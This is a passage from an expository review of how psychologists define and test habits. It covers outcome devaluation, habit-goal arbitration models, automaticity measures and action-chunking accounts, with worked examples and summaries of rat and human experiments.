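The weight w depends on how widely the values of H and G vary across the actions open to the animal. H varies widely when the animal nearly always does the same thing in this situation, which raises w and favours habit. When some actions bring much more reward than others, G varies widely, and w falls in favour of goals. Habit therefore takes over sooner on interval schedules, where pressing faster brings the rat little extra reward, than on ratio schedules.

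In an invented example, a rat with little training has an H of 0.3 and a w of 0.2. While it wants the pellets, G is 1, and its drive to press is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.86. When the pellets lose their value, G falls to 0 and the drive to 0.06. After long training, H is 0.9 and w is 0.8. Devaluation then makes little difference, because the drive only falls from 0.92 to 0.72. The example holds w constant during devaluation to keep the arithmetic simple.

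Overtrained rats soon stop pressing once the lever delivers disgusting pellets. On Thorndike's account, they stop because each bad pellet weakens the link between lever and pressing. In the model, each press still strengthens that link, but the rat stops because pressing is now clearly worse than the alternatives, which shifts weight back to goal-directed control. If the model is right, the habit should still be there when the rat first stops, and it should reappear if something weakens goal-directed control. On Thorndike's account, less of the habit should remain.

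Some of Adams's results are harder for the model to explain, because his rats became insensitive to devaluation without making any extra presses. The arbiter might explain the effect of free pellets, if getting food without pressing makes pressing seem to matter less. It offers no obvious explanation for the effect of spreading the same presses over more days.

The model can also fit the human experiments in which longer training made no difference, because the arbiter may have kept giving most of the weight to goals. Like other claims about hidden habits, this explanation is hard to refute unless an experimenter can predict the weight in advance.

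### Testing the effect of repetition

A clearer prediction concerns perseveration, the tendency to repeat earlier choices regardless of their outcomes. If two options are equally good but a person has chosen one far more often, H is higher for that option, and the person should keep favouring it. Most experiments cannot test this, because people choose the better option more often, so value and repetition rise together.

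Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, separated repetition from reward. In one task, they varied how often people chose an option independently of how much it was worth. In another, people chose what the experimenters told them to and earned nothing for it. The more often people had chosen an option during training, the stronger their habit was at test. Watson and colleagues had written in 2022 that the model by Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig lacked direct experimental support, and these experiments provide some. Collingwood adds that a model with habits learned by repetition best explained how most participants behaved in Hardwick's experiment, where people had to respond in a hurry.

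But Nebe and colleagues also compared their two tasks with established ones, including tests of devaluation, contingency degradation and model-free learning. They found no evidence that the tasks measured the same thing, and none of the tasks was related to how habitual people said they were in everyday life. So repetition does affect later choices, but it is still unclear whether this effect makes someone drive to the office on a Saturday. Wendy Wood, who studies everyday habits, made a similar point about the original model in The Brown Daily Herald. She said that it shows what is possible, and that researchers now have to show how it works in daily life.

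### Other ways a cue could produce a response

De Houwer points out that researchers can only infer an S-R link from behaviour, and that other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. One is memory for particular occasions. The junction may remind the driver of earlier drives, and because he turned on nearly all of them, he turns again. On this account, he has stored more memories of turning over the years rather than strengthened a single link.

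The two explanations differ in some of their predictions. If people retrieve particular occasions, the most recent ones should matter most, as Giesen and colleagues argued from their experiments with coloured words. People also sometimes respond automatically to a cue after being told what to do, without any practice. A link that grows only with repetition cannot easily explain this, but retrieval might, because a memory can contain an instruction.

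Recency is hard to use to decide between them because habit strength, H, already gives more weight to recent actions. In the rule for H, with the learning rate α at 0.1, the latest action contributes 0.1 to the total, the one before it 0.09 and the one before that 0.081. If α were 1, H would depend only on what the animal did last time. An experimenter would need to find an effect that the rule cannot produce with any learning rate, such as an effect of instructions alone.

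De Houwer's other alternative comes from predictive coding, a family of theories in which the brain constantly models the world and chooses actions based on its predictions. The driver's brain might use a detailed model that includes where he wants to go, or a shallow one that includes little more than the fact that he turns at this junction. With the shallow model, he would turn in response to the cue without considering the outcome, but the turn would come from a simple prediction rather than a separate kind of association.

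Colwill's experiment does not rule out either alternative. The light may have reminded her rats of particular occasions when they had poked their noses into the hole, or led them to predict that they would do so again. Her experiment shows that a cue can bring a response to mind, which is consistent with all three explanations.

The alternatives also create a problem for the definition. A memory of last Tuesday's drive may well include arriving at the office. If this memory makes the driver turn on Saturday, the outcome is part of what triggered the turn, although he does not want to go there. A definition that requires a link with no outcome in it would exclude this turn, even though it is the kind of mistake psychologists want to explain. De Houwer would avoid this by leaving S-R links out of the definition, so that researchers could call a behaviour habitual if a cue causes it and it is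 not directed at a goal, whatever the mechanism.

### Why the outcome test is still needed

Removing S-R links from the definition makes the absence of a goal even more important. An experimenter can show that a cue causes a response by presenting and removing the cue, but this does not exclude a goal, as the rats' pressing during the unreliable signal demonstrates. The cue definition therefore still requires the outcome test, but insensitivity no longer has to establish habit by itself, because the cue's control over a specific response provides positive evidence. Devaluation only has to rule out that the cue works by indicating how to get something the animal wants.

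In the model, the driver's H for turning can be close to 1 even on a Saturday when he goes straight on, because w is low. To test whether the junction prompts him, an experimenter could reason as Turner and Balleine did. Suppose the driver knows of another turning that also leads to the office but has never taken it. If he drifts towards the familiar turning on a distracted Saturday because he still half intends to go to work, he should sometimes drift towards the other one too. If he drifts only at the familiar junction, the junction is probably prompting him.

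## Habit as automatic behaviour

Social and health psychologists define a habit as behaviour that a situation prompts automatically because the person has often behaved that way in it before. A driver who has just taken the wrong turning, for example, will often say that she did it automatically. These psychologists rarely test for habit by devaluing an outcome, because they want to know why people floss, snack or take the bus. Like the cue definition, theirs requires a familiar trigger, but it also depends on how the behaviour comes about, for example whether the person decided to do it or had to concentrate.

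Wood and colleagues describe two steps in habitual action. The context brings the response to mind, and people then tend to carry it out, because merely thinking of an action inclines them to do it. They can stop themselves if they have the motivation and the opportunity. A habit can serve a goal without depending on it. Someone who always fastens their seatbelt is safer for it, but need not think of safety, even unconsciously, each time.

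*Habits in Everyday Life* (Wood, Quinn and Kashy, 2002) reports two diary studies in which people recorded every hour what they were doing, thinking and feeling. Behaviour counted as habitual if people did it almost daily in stable circumstances. During habitual behaviour, people were likely to be thinking about something else, while at other times their thoughts tended to match what they were doing. This suggests that habitual behaviour needs little attention, but not that it lacks a purpose. A man who plans his lunch while driving to work may still be driving because he wants to get there.

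Gardner and colleagues add an impulse to act between the cue and the behaviour. They expect a person who resists this impulse to feel a growing conscious urge to give in. Critics object that people may confuse "impulse" with impulsive behaviour, and that a cue bringing a response to mind explains the same facts without an impulse.

It is also unclear whether anyone can observe the impulse. Leeho, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *The Habit Impulse*, reviewed behavioural tasks, questionnaires, reaction times and brain measures. Most existing measures of habit capture the resulting behaviour, not the preparation for it. Leeho and colleagues conclude that a failure to detect the impulse could mean either that it doesn't exist or that the methods are inadequate, so for now the impulse is more a useful assumption than a finding.

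### Deciding automatically and acting automatically

Gardner, Lally and Labudek, in *Introducing the Habit Theory and Application Special Interest Group*, distinguish habitually "deciding" to exercise from habitually "doing" it. Psychologists call the first habitual instigation and the second habitual execution. A runner who puts on her shoes at seven every morning without considering whether to go, and then pays close attention to her pace, shows habitual instigation. A swimmer who debates with himself every time about going, but swims his lengths while thinking about dinner, shows habitual execution. According to *Associations do not energize behavior*, the psychologist Kurt Lewin made a similar distinction much earlier, between habits that satisfy a need, such as taking cocaine, and habits of execution. He held that only habits of execution make behaviour faster or readier with repetition.

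Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, asked 105 people in Britain and Australia about their current behaviour six times a day for a week. Participants reported that 65% of the behaviours were habitually instigated, 88% were habitually executed and 76% were in line with their intentions. Compared with other behaviour, exercise was more often habitually instigated but less often habitually executed, so the two do not always increase together.

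These percentages also imply that at least 41% of the behaviours were both habitually instigated and in line with an intention, since 65% and 76% add up to 141%. That does not mean the intention caused them, and people may not know what prompted them to act. But this much overlap suggests that "habitual" and "intended" should not be treated as opposites.

The distinction between starting an action habitually and carrying it out habitually matters for changing behaviour. Gardner and colleagues suggest that disrupting the habit of starting a shower would make people shower less often, while changing the habits they follow in the shower might make each one shorter. The distinction also matters for the outcome criterion, because a devaluation test measures whether, or how often, a rat presses the lever, but not how much attention the rat needs to press it. Most theorists call an action habitual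 only if a person both starts it and carries it out habitually, but Gardner and colleagues accept either. By their standard, at least 88% of the behaviours in Rebar's study were habitual, including many that people might have dropped at once if they had stopped being worthwhile.

### Five features that come apart

"Automatic" has several meanings. Du, Krakauer and Haith list five features that psychologists have used to characterise automatic behaviour in *The relationship between habits and motor skills in humans*. The table gives a simple test for each.

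| Feature | Meaning | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The person responds soon after the cue | Limit the time they have to prepare |
| Efficiency | The behaviour takes little attention or effort | Give them a second task at the same time |
| Lack of intention | They did not decide to do it | See whether the cue prompts it when they mean to do something else |
| Lack of awareness | They do not notice the cue or what they are doing | Ask them about it |
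| Difficulty of stopping | They cannot easily withhold or interrupt it | Tell them to stop |

Behaviour that seems automatic does not always have all five features, and Du and colleagues conclude that none is a satisfactory hallmark by itself. They also discuss William James's absent-minded man, who went upstairs to dress for dinner, took off one garment after another and ended up in bed. He undressed on purpose and could hardly have been unconscious of doing it, but he did not intend to go to bed.

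Practice can make behaviour efficient without making it inflexible. Haith and Krakauer (2018), in *The multiple effects of practice*, describe an experiment in which people made a series of decisions while doing a second, demanding task. At first, the second task interfered with choosing actions that suited their goals. With practice, they could do both tasks well, and their choices still followed their goals.

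How hard it is to stop a practised response depends partly on what else the person is doing. Van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits*, gave half their participants something to keep in mind during a devaluation test. These people more often failed to hold back a practised response when its outcome had lost its value. The extra load did not change how much they had practised, so the same learned response can be harder to stop when a person is less free to concentrate.

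Questionnaires combine several of these features. The most popular one in research on eating and exercise, the Self-Report Habit Index, has 12 items. In *Towards parsimony in habit measurement*, Gardner, Abraham and colleagues (2012) say these cover automaticity, how often people do something and how far they see it as part of who they are. They tested a shorter version limited to automaticity. In *Re-evaluating the self-report habit index*, Reyes Fernández, Monge-Rojas and colleagues (2019) found that three dimensions described the full index better: lack of awareness, lack of control and a history of repetition. Even this model did not fit answers about snacking well, and the structure differed between snacking and physical activity. Two people with the same score may therefore have different reasons for calling something a habit.

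### A typist, an instruction and an unconscious goal

A skilled typist works quickly, with little effort and without choosing each finger movement, yet she stops in the middle of a word if someone calls her name. Her typing still seems automatic, which suggests that automatic behaviour need not be hard to stop. If so, her typing should count as a habit, because she has repeated it thousands of times at the same keyboard. Under the outcome criterion it is not a habit, because she also stops when she learns that nobody needs the document.

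If a skilled typist uses a foreign keyboard on which a few symbols have moved, she will probably press some of the old keys. Haith and Krakauer use this example to show that skilled typing is habitual. She can start and stop at will, but she cannot immediately change which finger she uses for which symbol. The question of whether "typing" is a habit covers both of these aspects.

The second case involves no practice. An experimenter tells someone to press a key whenever a square appears, and the person presses at the first square before having time to think. De Houwer has pointed out that people sometimes respond automatically to a cue after merely being told what to do. Nobody would call a first response a habit. Wood and Gardner both avoid classifying it as one by requiring that the person learned the response through repetition, but then learning history, rather than automaticity, distinguishes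 the habit from the instructed response.

An experimenter who sees only the response cannot easily tell a newly instructed person from someone with four days of practice. The experimenter could cancel the instruction. The newly instructed person should then find it easy to stop, while the practiced person should still press the key when hurried. This prediction seems reasonable, but the test would identify the habit by its persistence after it had stopped being useful, which is close to the outcome criterion.

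Goals can also work automatically, and can make behaviour more flexible when they do. Wood and colleagues describe an experiment by Hassin and colleagues (2009) in which the correct choices changed several times without warning. The experimenters had activated an achievement goal in some participants without their awareness. These participants adapted to the changes, while the others tended to persist with choices that had worked before. Wood and colleagues add that a habit produces one particular response, whereas an unconscious goal can lead to many different actions, so a hungry person who wants comfort might choose pizza, fried chicken or pie. A definition of habit as automatic behaviour therefore needs a criterion other than lack of awareness to exclude the automatic pursuit of goals.

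### Whether automatic behaviour ignores its outcome

If automaticity and insensitivity to outcomes were two signs of the same thing, the two definitions of habit would differ only in unusual cases. People who perform an action more automatically would also find it harder to stop when its outcome loses value.

Research on everyday behaviour seemed to support this. In many studies, people's intentions predicted their behaviour less well when they had strong habits. Wood and colleagues cite a study in which bus passengers with strong habits kept taking the bus whatever their intentions, and however the researchers worded the questions about those intentions. But Gardner and colleagues point out that such studies usually compare a strong habit of, say, spending money with a weak intention to spend it, which is different from a strong intention to save. Among people who firmly intended to act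 against a habit, the habit sometimes prevailed in laboratory studies but often did not in observational ones.

In *Two facets of automaticity* (2025 preprint, revised 2026), Gera, Camerer and O'Doherty compared the two properties directly. They measured how fluently people performed a practised action, using its speed and the consistency of its timing, and tested for habit by devaluing the outcome. People who performed the action more fluently were less habitual. They confirmed this in a second study with a preregistered analysis, and found it again in three independent datasets with different tasks, lengths of training and kinds of action. The five datasets include 1,065 people.

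Judging habit by fluency would therefore tend to pick out people whom the devaluation test does not class as habitual. Gera and colleagues explain this by separating the automatic execution of an action from its automatic selection, which is close to the distinction between execution and instigation. Their other main result fits this explanation. When people selected the habitual response by mistake, they executed it as fluently as usual after long training, but less fluently after short training.

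The result compares different people, so it does not show that becoming more fluent protects a person against habits. People who take more care over an experiment might both perform more smoothly and pay more attention when an outcome loses its value. The first version of *Two facets of automaticity* had a subtitle claiming that motor automaticity "opposes habit formation". The revised subtitle refers only to an inverse relationship, which describes the evidence better.

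Fluency measures how a response is executed, so asking people how automatic a response feels may be a fairer test of the automaticity definition. Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022) did this using a computer game in *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*. Players collected ice creams from passing vans and scooters, each with a logo that showed which of four ice creams it carried. They had to press a key within 0.6 seconds, before the ice cream came into view. In rounds with vans, two ice creams earned a point and the other two lost a point. In rounds with scooters, these values were reversed. During training, each combination of vehicle and logo therefore always required the same response, although each ice cream was worth collecting only half the time.

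In the test, vans and scooters appeared together, and players had to collect two named ice creams whichever vehicle carried them. For some vehicles, they now had to withhold a response they had always made. Watson and colleagues compared errors on these vehicles with errors on vehicles that had never required a response and still didn't. Players should not have responded to either kind, so a habit would show up as a difference in errors, whereas in the usual devaluation test it shows up as the absence of a difference.

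Before the test, players rated how automatic each response was on a four-item scale, with items such as whether they did it "without thinking".

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 28 | 39 |
| Length of training | One session | Eight days |
| Times each vehicle appeared, less and more training | 32 and 96 | 74 and 518 |
| Average automaticity rating out of 7, less and more training | 4.35 and 4.50 (pressing only) | 4.8 and 5.3 (all responses) |
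| More slips after more training? | No | No |
| Correlation between automaticity and slips, less training | −0.01 | −0.13 |
| Correlation between automaticity and slips, more training | 0.00 | 0.48 |

In both experiments, players made more errors when the correct response was the opposite of the one they had practised. They almost always remembered which vehicle carried which ice cream, so forgetting does not explain the errors. More repetition made responses feel more automatic but did not make players slip more often. In the second experiment, though, players who rated their most practised responses as more automatic did slip more on them.

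These results are compatible, because one concerns the effect of training and the other concerns differences between people. Extra practice might make everyone's responses feel slightly more automatic without causing more slips, while some people are more prone than others to both automatic responses and slips. Players rated automaticity before the test, so their performance in it could not have influenced their ratings. But the correlation appeared in only one of the experiments, and with 39 people its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.69. It is the best evidence here that ratings of automaticity can reveal something about insensitivity to outcomes, at least after extensive practice.

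The broader comparison by Nebe and colleagues is less encouraging. They predicted that their six laboratory measures of habit would all be positively related to one another, and that the measures together would be related to three questionnaires about everyday habits. They found no support for either prediction, even though they trained people for four or five days on most of the tasks so that habits could develop.

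### Bad measures or several kinds of habit

One explanation is that the measures are too unreliable to agree. If someone's score on a test changes a great deal from one day to the next, it cannot correlate strongly with anything. A standard formula gives the size of the problem:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Reliability runs from 0, for a score that is pure noise, to 1. Suppose two tests measure tendencies that really correlate at 0.6. If the tests' reliabilities are 0.25 and 0.36, the expected correlation between their scores is 0.6 × √(0.25 × 0.36), or 0.18, which a researcher could easily miss. If both reliabilities are 0.8, the expected correlation is 0.48.

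In *Assessing the Validity Evidence for Habit Measures Based on Time Pressure*, Martínez-López and colleagues compared two measures of habit in the same people, who trained for four days on each of two tasks. The first measure was how often people gave an old response when rushed, after the correct response had changed. The second, from a task that used devaluation, was how much people slowed down when they had to act against their training. In earlier research, both measures had shown stronger habits after long training than after minimal training. Both were reliable in this study, but they were not related to each other. The study could have missed a weak relationship, but because both measures were reliable, noise is unlikely to explain the absence of a strong one.

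Noise is an even worse explanation for Gera and colleagues' result. Unreliable tests pull a correlation towards zero, but they don't repeatedly turn a positive relationship into a negative one.

A test can also be reliable but measure something other than habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found that people changed their behaviour less when devaluation had worked less well on them. If some people consistently misunderstand instructions or don't care about the outcome, their devaluation scores will be stable but poor measures of habit. This could explain why devaluation tests disagree with other measures, and perhaps why careful, fluent performers seem less habitual. If so, that would be a reason to fix the tests before concluding that habit is several things.

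However, *Effects of Habit and Intention on Behavior*, a meta-analysis, found that different measures of habit converged in a way that suggests a single underlying factor. But it calls for more research using experiments and measures other than self-report. People may give consistent answers across two questionnaires about their own behaviour for many reasons, including their beliefs about what a habit is.

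The second explanation, that "habit" names several things, seems to fit the laboratory results better. Poor measurement probably explains some of the disagreement, but not why reliable measures fail to correlate or why one relationship is repeatedly the opposite of what was expected. Rafei and colleagues are more cautious and do not infer separate types of habit from their own diverging tests. Two tests may also diverge because they require people to resist the same learned tendency in different ways.

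### Habit and skill

Speed, efficiency and habit might be distinct effects of practice that usually occur together. Haith and Krakauer explain them by "caching", a computing term for storing the result of a calculation to avoid repeating it. An experienced driver, for example, no longer has to work out which pedal to press. Looking up a stored answer is faster and takes less effort than working it out, but the answer may be out of date. Speed, efficiency and habit should therefore increase together when practice stores a single link from a cue to a response.

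Most behaviour has more than one step. A red light gives a driver the goal of stopping, and that goal leads her to press the brake. She could store either step:

| Stored step | If green now means stop | If the pedals change places |
|---|---|---|
| From red light to stopping | She still stops at red | She copes |
| From stopping to the brake pedal | She copes | She presses the wrong pedal |

She reacts faster in both cases, but her habit is different in each. An experimenter who changed only the traffic lights would find a habit in the first case and none in the second. If researchers test different steps without realizing it, even reliable measures of habit may well give conflicting results.

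Du and colleagues conclude that habit and automaticity are the same if both words refer to these intermediate steps rather than to the whole behaviour. They distinguish habit from skill, because someone can do something habitually and badly, and most skills need some flexibility. A footballer may be inventive about where to pass the ball but always kick it with the same foot. In their view, expert practice often consists of breaking a habit that has become a limitation and building a better one.

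The same analysis helps explain behaviours that people call habits but that no cue seems to trigger directly. Du and colleagues remark that nobody rushes in for a workout simply because they pass the gym. They also suggest that a writer who always drinks coffee at her desk may do so because writing makes her anxious and coffee relieves the anxiety. Her habit would then be to want relief when she writes, and she might choose flexibly how to get it. By the usual devaluation test, her coffee drinking could be goal-directed, even though the goal itself arises from habit.

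Caching is still more of an outline than a theory. In *How can caching explain automaticity?*, Nir Fresco's group at the Epistemology & Cognition Lab asks whether it is a computational model that makes testable predictions or only a metaphor borrowed from computers. If psychologists can always propose another hidden step after seeing the results, caching will fit any result. The definition of habit as automatic behaviour is also broad. Nearly everything an adult does includes some step that practice has made automatic, so calling an action habitual is not very informative unless one specifies which step is meant.

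Naming the step leads to a new test for the driver's colleague, who goes straight on without trouble on a free Saturday. One could close his usual road on a workday, tell him the night before, and see whether he turns into it anyway. This would test whether his goal of getting to work has become tied to that particular route, which the Saturday drive can't test because he doesn't have that goal then.

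## Habit as a chunked sequence of actions

If the driver's colleague turns into the closed road, he may have decided only to go to work. The turn would then follow as part of a series of movements that years of repetition had joined together. Psychologists call such a series an action chunk. *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2013) gives the example of someone who chooses a restaurant across the road. He walks to the crossing, looks left and crosses without planning each step, and starts choosing again when he sees the menu. On this view, the habit is the series of steps, and the person uses it to reach a goal.

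On this view, insensitivity to outcomes is a side effect of joining actions into a sequence rather than what makes an action a habit. It should appear only when the outcome that loses value comes at a particular point in the sequence.

### How actions join together

Dezfouli and Balleine, in *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning*, set out the original proposal, which works as follows:

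1. At first, the animal plans each action separately, by looking ahead to what it will bring.
2. With practice, it learns that one action is nearly always the right thing to do after another, and joins the two into a unit.
3. When it next has to choose, it compares this unit with the other things it could do. It takes account of what the whole unit usually earns and where it ends, but not of the separate steps.
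4. Once the unit has started, each action triggers the next, whatever the result of the one before.
5. When the unit ends, the animal goes back to planning.

Engineers call the fourth step open-loop control, as opposed to closed-loop control, in which the result of each action helps determine the next. In one experiment, a monkey learned to push three buttons in a fixed order as they lit up. When the experimenters moved the third light to a different button, the monkey still pushed the old one on the first trial and sometimes on the second. With enough training, animals often push the next button before it lights up.

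A cue may start such a sequence, but after that each action triggers the next, a role that the cue definition assigns to the cue. The person or animal still uses their senses to guide each movement, but doesn't reconsider what to do next. For example, a man who crosses the road out of habit can still step over a puddle.

Joining actions saves time but risks mistakes. According to Dezfouli and Balleine, an animal should join two actions when

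average reward rate × time saved > average loss from not checking

Suppose a rat's first action leads equally often to two different situations. In one, going to the food tray is the best thing to do. In the other, the tray holds one drop of juice, but a different action would earn two. A rat that always goes to the tray therefore loses an average of 0.5 drops. In one of Dezfouli and Balleine's simulations, planning an action takes 0.4 seconds, while running the next action in a sequence takes 0.1. If the rat earns one drop a second, it can earn 0.3 drops in the 0.3 seconds saved, which is less than it loses, so it should keep checking which situation it is in before acting. If it earns two drops a second, it can earn 0.6 drops in that time, so it should run the two actions as a sequence. The rat needs a lot of experience to estimate the loss reliably, so sequences should form only late in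 training.

### A change that the planner does not see

A man can walk to the station through a park or along a street. Reaching the station is worth 10 to him. The effort of walking subtracts 2 on the street and 4 in the park, but the park has a pond he enjoys, which adds 3. The street is therefore worth 10 − 2 = 8 and the park 10 − 4 + 3 = 9.

After months of walking through the park, he has joined two actions, walking to the pond and walking on to the station, into one unit. For this unit he keeps only the total value of what happens along the way, 3 − 4 = −1, and adds the current value of reaching the station. One evening he reads news that affects his journey.

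| What he reads | Street | Park, planned step by step | Park, as one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| The pond is empty | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| No trains are running | −2 | −1 | −1 |

If he planned each step, he would take the street after hearing the news about the pond. But the total he keeps for the park still includes the pond, so he compares 9 with 8 and walks through the park as usual. He knows the pond is empty and would say so if asked, but he doesn't use this knowledge when he chooses. The news about the trains does affect his choice, because the station comes at the end of the sequence. Staying at home is worth 0, so he stays at home.

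One walk past the empty pond begins to correct the mistake. That walk was worth −4, and if he moves his total halfway from −1 to −4, it becomes −2.5. The park is then worth 7.5, and he takes the street the next day. Similarly, overtrained rats soon slow down once the lever delivers the devalued pellets.

A rat's pellet can also resemble the pond, although it seems to come at the end of the rat's action, like the station. If it did come at the end, the rat should notice when it loses value. But a rat in a box repeats a cycle of pressing the lever, going to the tray, eating and returning to the lever. Dezfouli and Balleine propose that after long training the rat joins going to the tray and the next press into one sequence, which puts the pellet in the middle. After 3,000 choices, their simulated rat immediately stopped pressing for a devalued pellet. After 9,000 choices, it had formed this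 sequence and kept pressing.

This explanation is ingenious but rather convenient. If the rat had grouped each press only with the tray visit that follows, the pellet would come at the end of the sequence and the rat should stay sensitive to its value. The theory therefore needs evidence, independent of the devaluation test, of where a rat's sequences begin and end.

### Two key presses and a slot machine

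Dezfouli and Balleine looked for such evidence in people, using a gambling game adapted from one by Daw and colleagues. Fifteen people played 270 rounds each. In each round, they pressed one of two keys to bring up one of two slot machines, then pressed one of the same two keys to play it, and won either money or nothing. Each key led to its own machine 70% of the time and to the other machine 30%. The chance of winning with each key on each machine was either 0.7 or 0.2 and often changed, so the value of reaching a machine kept rising and falling.

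The rounds in which a key led to the unusual machine are the most informative. Suppose someone presses left, reaches the machine that usually follows the right key, and wins. In the next round, a person who plans ahead should press right, because that key usually leads to the machine that just won, while a person who repeats whichever key press just won should press left again.

After a win, people were more likely to repeat their first key press whichever machine it had led to, but the increase was larger when the key had led to its usual machine. Their choices therefore tracked the machines' value, but not completely.

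Daw's group had explained this mixture by combining planning with model-free learning. Dezfouli and Balleine thought that people might instead be repeating a pair of key presses. If pressing left and then right has just won, a person may repeat that sequence and ignore the machine, which is now an intermediate outcome like the pond.

This predicts an odd mistake with the second key. Dezfouli and Balleine examined rounds in which people reached a different machine from the one in the previous round. Knowing the best key for one machine doesn't help predict the best key for the other. Yet people who had just won and pressed the same first key again also tended to press the same second key. People who changed their first key did not show this tendency, so it can't be explained simply by a preference for that second key on any machine.

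Reaction times fitted the same explanation. After a win, people who repeated their first key pressed the second key faster when it completed the previous pair than when it did not. After a loss there was no such difference, which suggests that changing keys does not in itself take longer. Dezfouli and Balleine also compared computational models of all the choices and estimated a 0.99 probability that models with sequences described people's choices better than models with model-free learning.

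The experiment is good evidence that people sometimes choose two actions together and carry out the second regardless of the result of the first. It is weaker evidence about habit, because each sequence was only two key presses long and a single win was enough to make people repeat it. That looks more like a quick strategy than the product of long practice. Dezfouli and Balleine also acknowledge that their results do not rule out every model-free account. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) later reported two experiments designed to separate the explanations, and they provided evidence that people do use model-free learning. Sequences may therefore explain some of what looks habitual in such games, but probably not all of it.

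### Rats that became sensitive again

The rule for joining actions implies that the sequence should eventually break up during extinction, when the lever no longer produces food. Acting quickly is useful only while there is reward to earn, and its benefit shrinks as the rat's average reward rate falls. Once the sequence breaks up, the rat should go back to planning each action and notice that it no longer wants the food.

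Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, tested this with 20 rats that pressed a lever for sugar solution. For the first three days of training, every press earned a reward. For the next twelve, the rats trained on interval schedules, with the average interval increasing from 15 seconds to 60. By the end, each rat had earned about 450 rewards. Half then acquired an aversion to the solution, and all took a ten-minute extinction test.

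For the first five minutes, the averse rats pressed about as much as the others, but in the last five minutes they pressed less. The difference between the two halves of the test was statistically significant (p = 0.026), so the result does not depend only on finding no difference at the start.

An S-R link alone cannot easily explain this pattern. Extinction should weaken the link equally in both groups, and nothing during the test could have taught only the averse rats to press less. They must have known what the lever used to produce. A rat can therefore have this knowledge while its behaviour appears habitual, which is a problem for the view that insensitivity means the knowledge has gone.

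The result is much less specific about sequences. Dezfouli and colleagues presume that the rats' sequences had broken up, but they report only how often the rats pressed, not whether presses and visits to the tray still occurred together. They point out that the absence of sugar might also have made the box seem like a different situation, or a less predictable one. A dual-system theorist could say that the goal-directed process took over again when pressing no longer produced sugar. The best independent support is another laboratory's finding that activity in the dorsolateral striatum marking the start and end of a practised sequence faded when the reward stopped. Damage to this region makes overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation again.

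The timing also makes the finding unusual, because the gap between averse rats and controls is often widest early in an extinction test. A rat must still be pressing when its sequences break up, or the experimenter will have nothing to measure.

### Sequences and stored values

Both chunking and model-free learning can explain why an overtrained rat ignores the devaluation of its pellets. They differ in what else they predict.

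| Test | Chunked sequence | Model-free learning |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome inside the sequence loses value | The animal continues | The animal continues |
| The outcome at the end loses value | The animal stops choosing the sequence | The animal continues |
| Something changes after the sequence has begun | The next action follows anyway | The animal responds to the new situation |
| Pressing begins to delay food | The animal continues until its reward rate has fallen | The animal learns from each delay |

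The third row concerns slips of action. Dezfouli and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they say that a model-free account does not anticipate these. A driver who has stored a high value for turning at a junction will turn there on a Saturday too, even without a learned sequence. The two accounts make different predictions only when the situation after the first action requires a different response. The sequence account predicts that the person will carry on regardless, as people did when they met a different slot machine.

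In *Studying human habit formation through motor sequence learning*, Grundmann, Arndt and colleagues (2025) produced such slips with a much longer sequence. A red dot appeared in one of four positions, and 31 people pressed the key that matched its position. Unknown to them, the dot followed a pattern of 12 positions that repeated hundreds of times over two days. In the test blocks, the dot skipped one position in every second repetition. Pressing the key for the skipped position counted as a slip.

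Slips became reliably more common with training in 29 of the 31 people. Each position always went with the same key, so a simple link between cue and response would have produced the correct press. The slips must therefore have come from the order of the sequence. But the median response time also fell, from 343 milliseconds in the first test block to 251 in the last, and faster people made more slips. The time allowed for each response also shrank as people improved, so some of the increase may be due to haste.

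Other work on sequences provides similar evidence. In *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, people sometimes had to choose the response most likely to earn a reward when a learned sequence called for a different one. A related 2026 study, *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, models the strength of a learned sequence as depending only on repetition, and found that a sequence helps people when it matches their goal. None of these experiments devalued an intermediate outcome, so they are stronger evidence for open-loop execution than for the explanation of devaluation.

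Chunking can also explain why rats with two levers often stay sensitive to devaluation after long training. If a rat leaving the tray sometimes goes to one lever and sometimes to the other, no single action always comes next, so no sequence forms. A model-free account can explain the same result, because a rat with two similar options has to keep planning to find out which is better. Dezfouli and colleagues note that the model-free explanation requires rewards that can change, whereas the chunking explanation requires only that the order of actions varies. An experimenter could distinguish the two by keeping the rewards constant.

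### Practised sequences for unwanted food

According to the second row of the table, an animal should give up even a well-practised sequence when the outcome at its end loses value. Dezfouli and Balleine cite an experiment by Ostlund and colleagues (2009) in which rats earned one food by making two responses in one order and another food by reversing the order. When one food lost its value, the rats performed its sequence less often. Both sequences contained the same two responses, so the rats could not have done this just by avoiding one response. They must have treated each order as a unit with its own outcome.

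In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, Garr and Delamater trained rats long enough to test whether this remains true of a thoroughly practised sequence. The rats earned a pellet by pressing a left lever and then a right one. Any other pair of presses earned nothing and led to a five-second wait. One group of 28 rats trained for 20 days and another of 27 for 60 days. The rats then ate their fill of either the kind of pellet they had earned or another kind, and took a five-minute extinction test.

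Rats with 60 days of practice performed the correct sequence more consistently than rats with 20 days. But both groups performed it less often after they had eaten their fill of the pellets it earned. On this measure, extensive practice had not made the sequence insensitive to its outcome.

The theory also predicts that a rat will hesitate before starting a sequence for food it does not want, but will then make the second press as quickly as usual. The rats with 20 days of training behaved this way, but those with 60 days started about as promptly as usual and then slowed down between the left lever and the right. If the two presses had become a single open-loop unit, the value of the pellet should not have affected the interval between them.

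Garr and Delamater call their data "partly inconsistent" with the theory. The inconsistency is somewhat weaker than it looks, because they tested the effect on each group's timing separately and did not show that the two groups differed. The groups were also equally fast at completing the sequence by the end of training, so the extra 40 days may not have strengthened the chunking. Still, the rats with the most practice should have shown the clearest chunking, and they were the ones that hesitated in the middle of the sequence.

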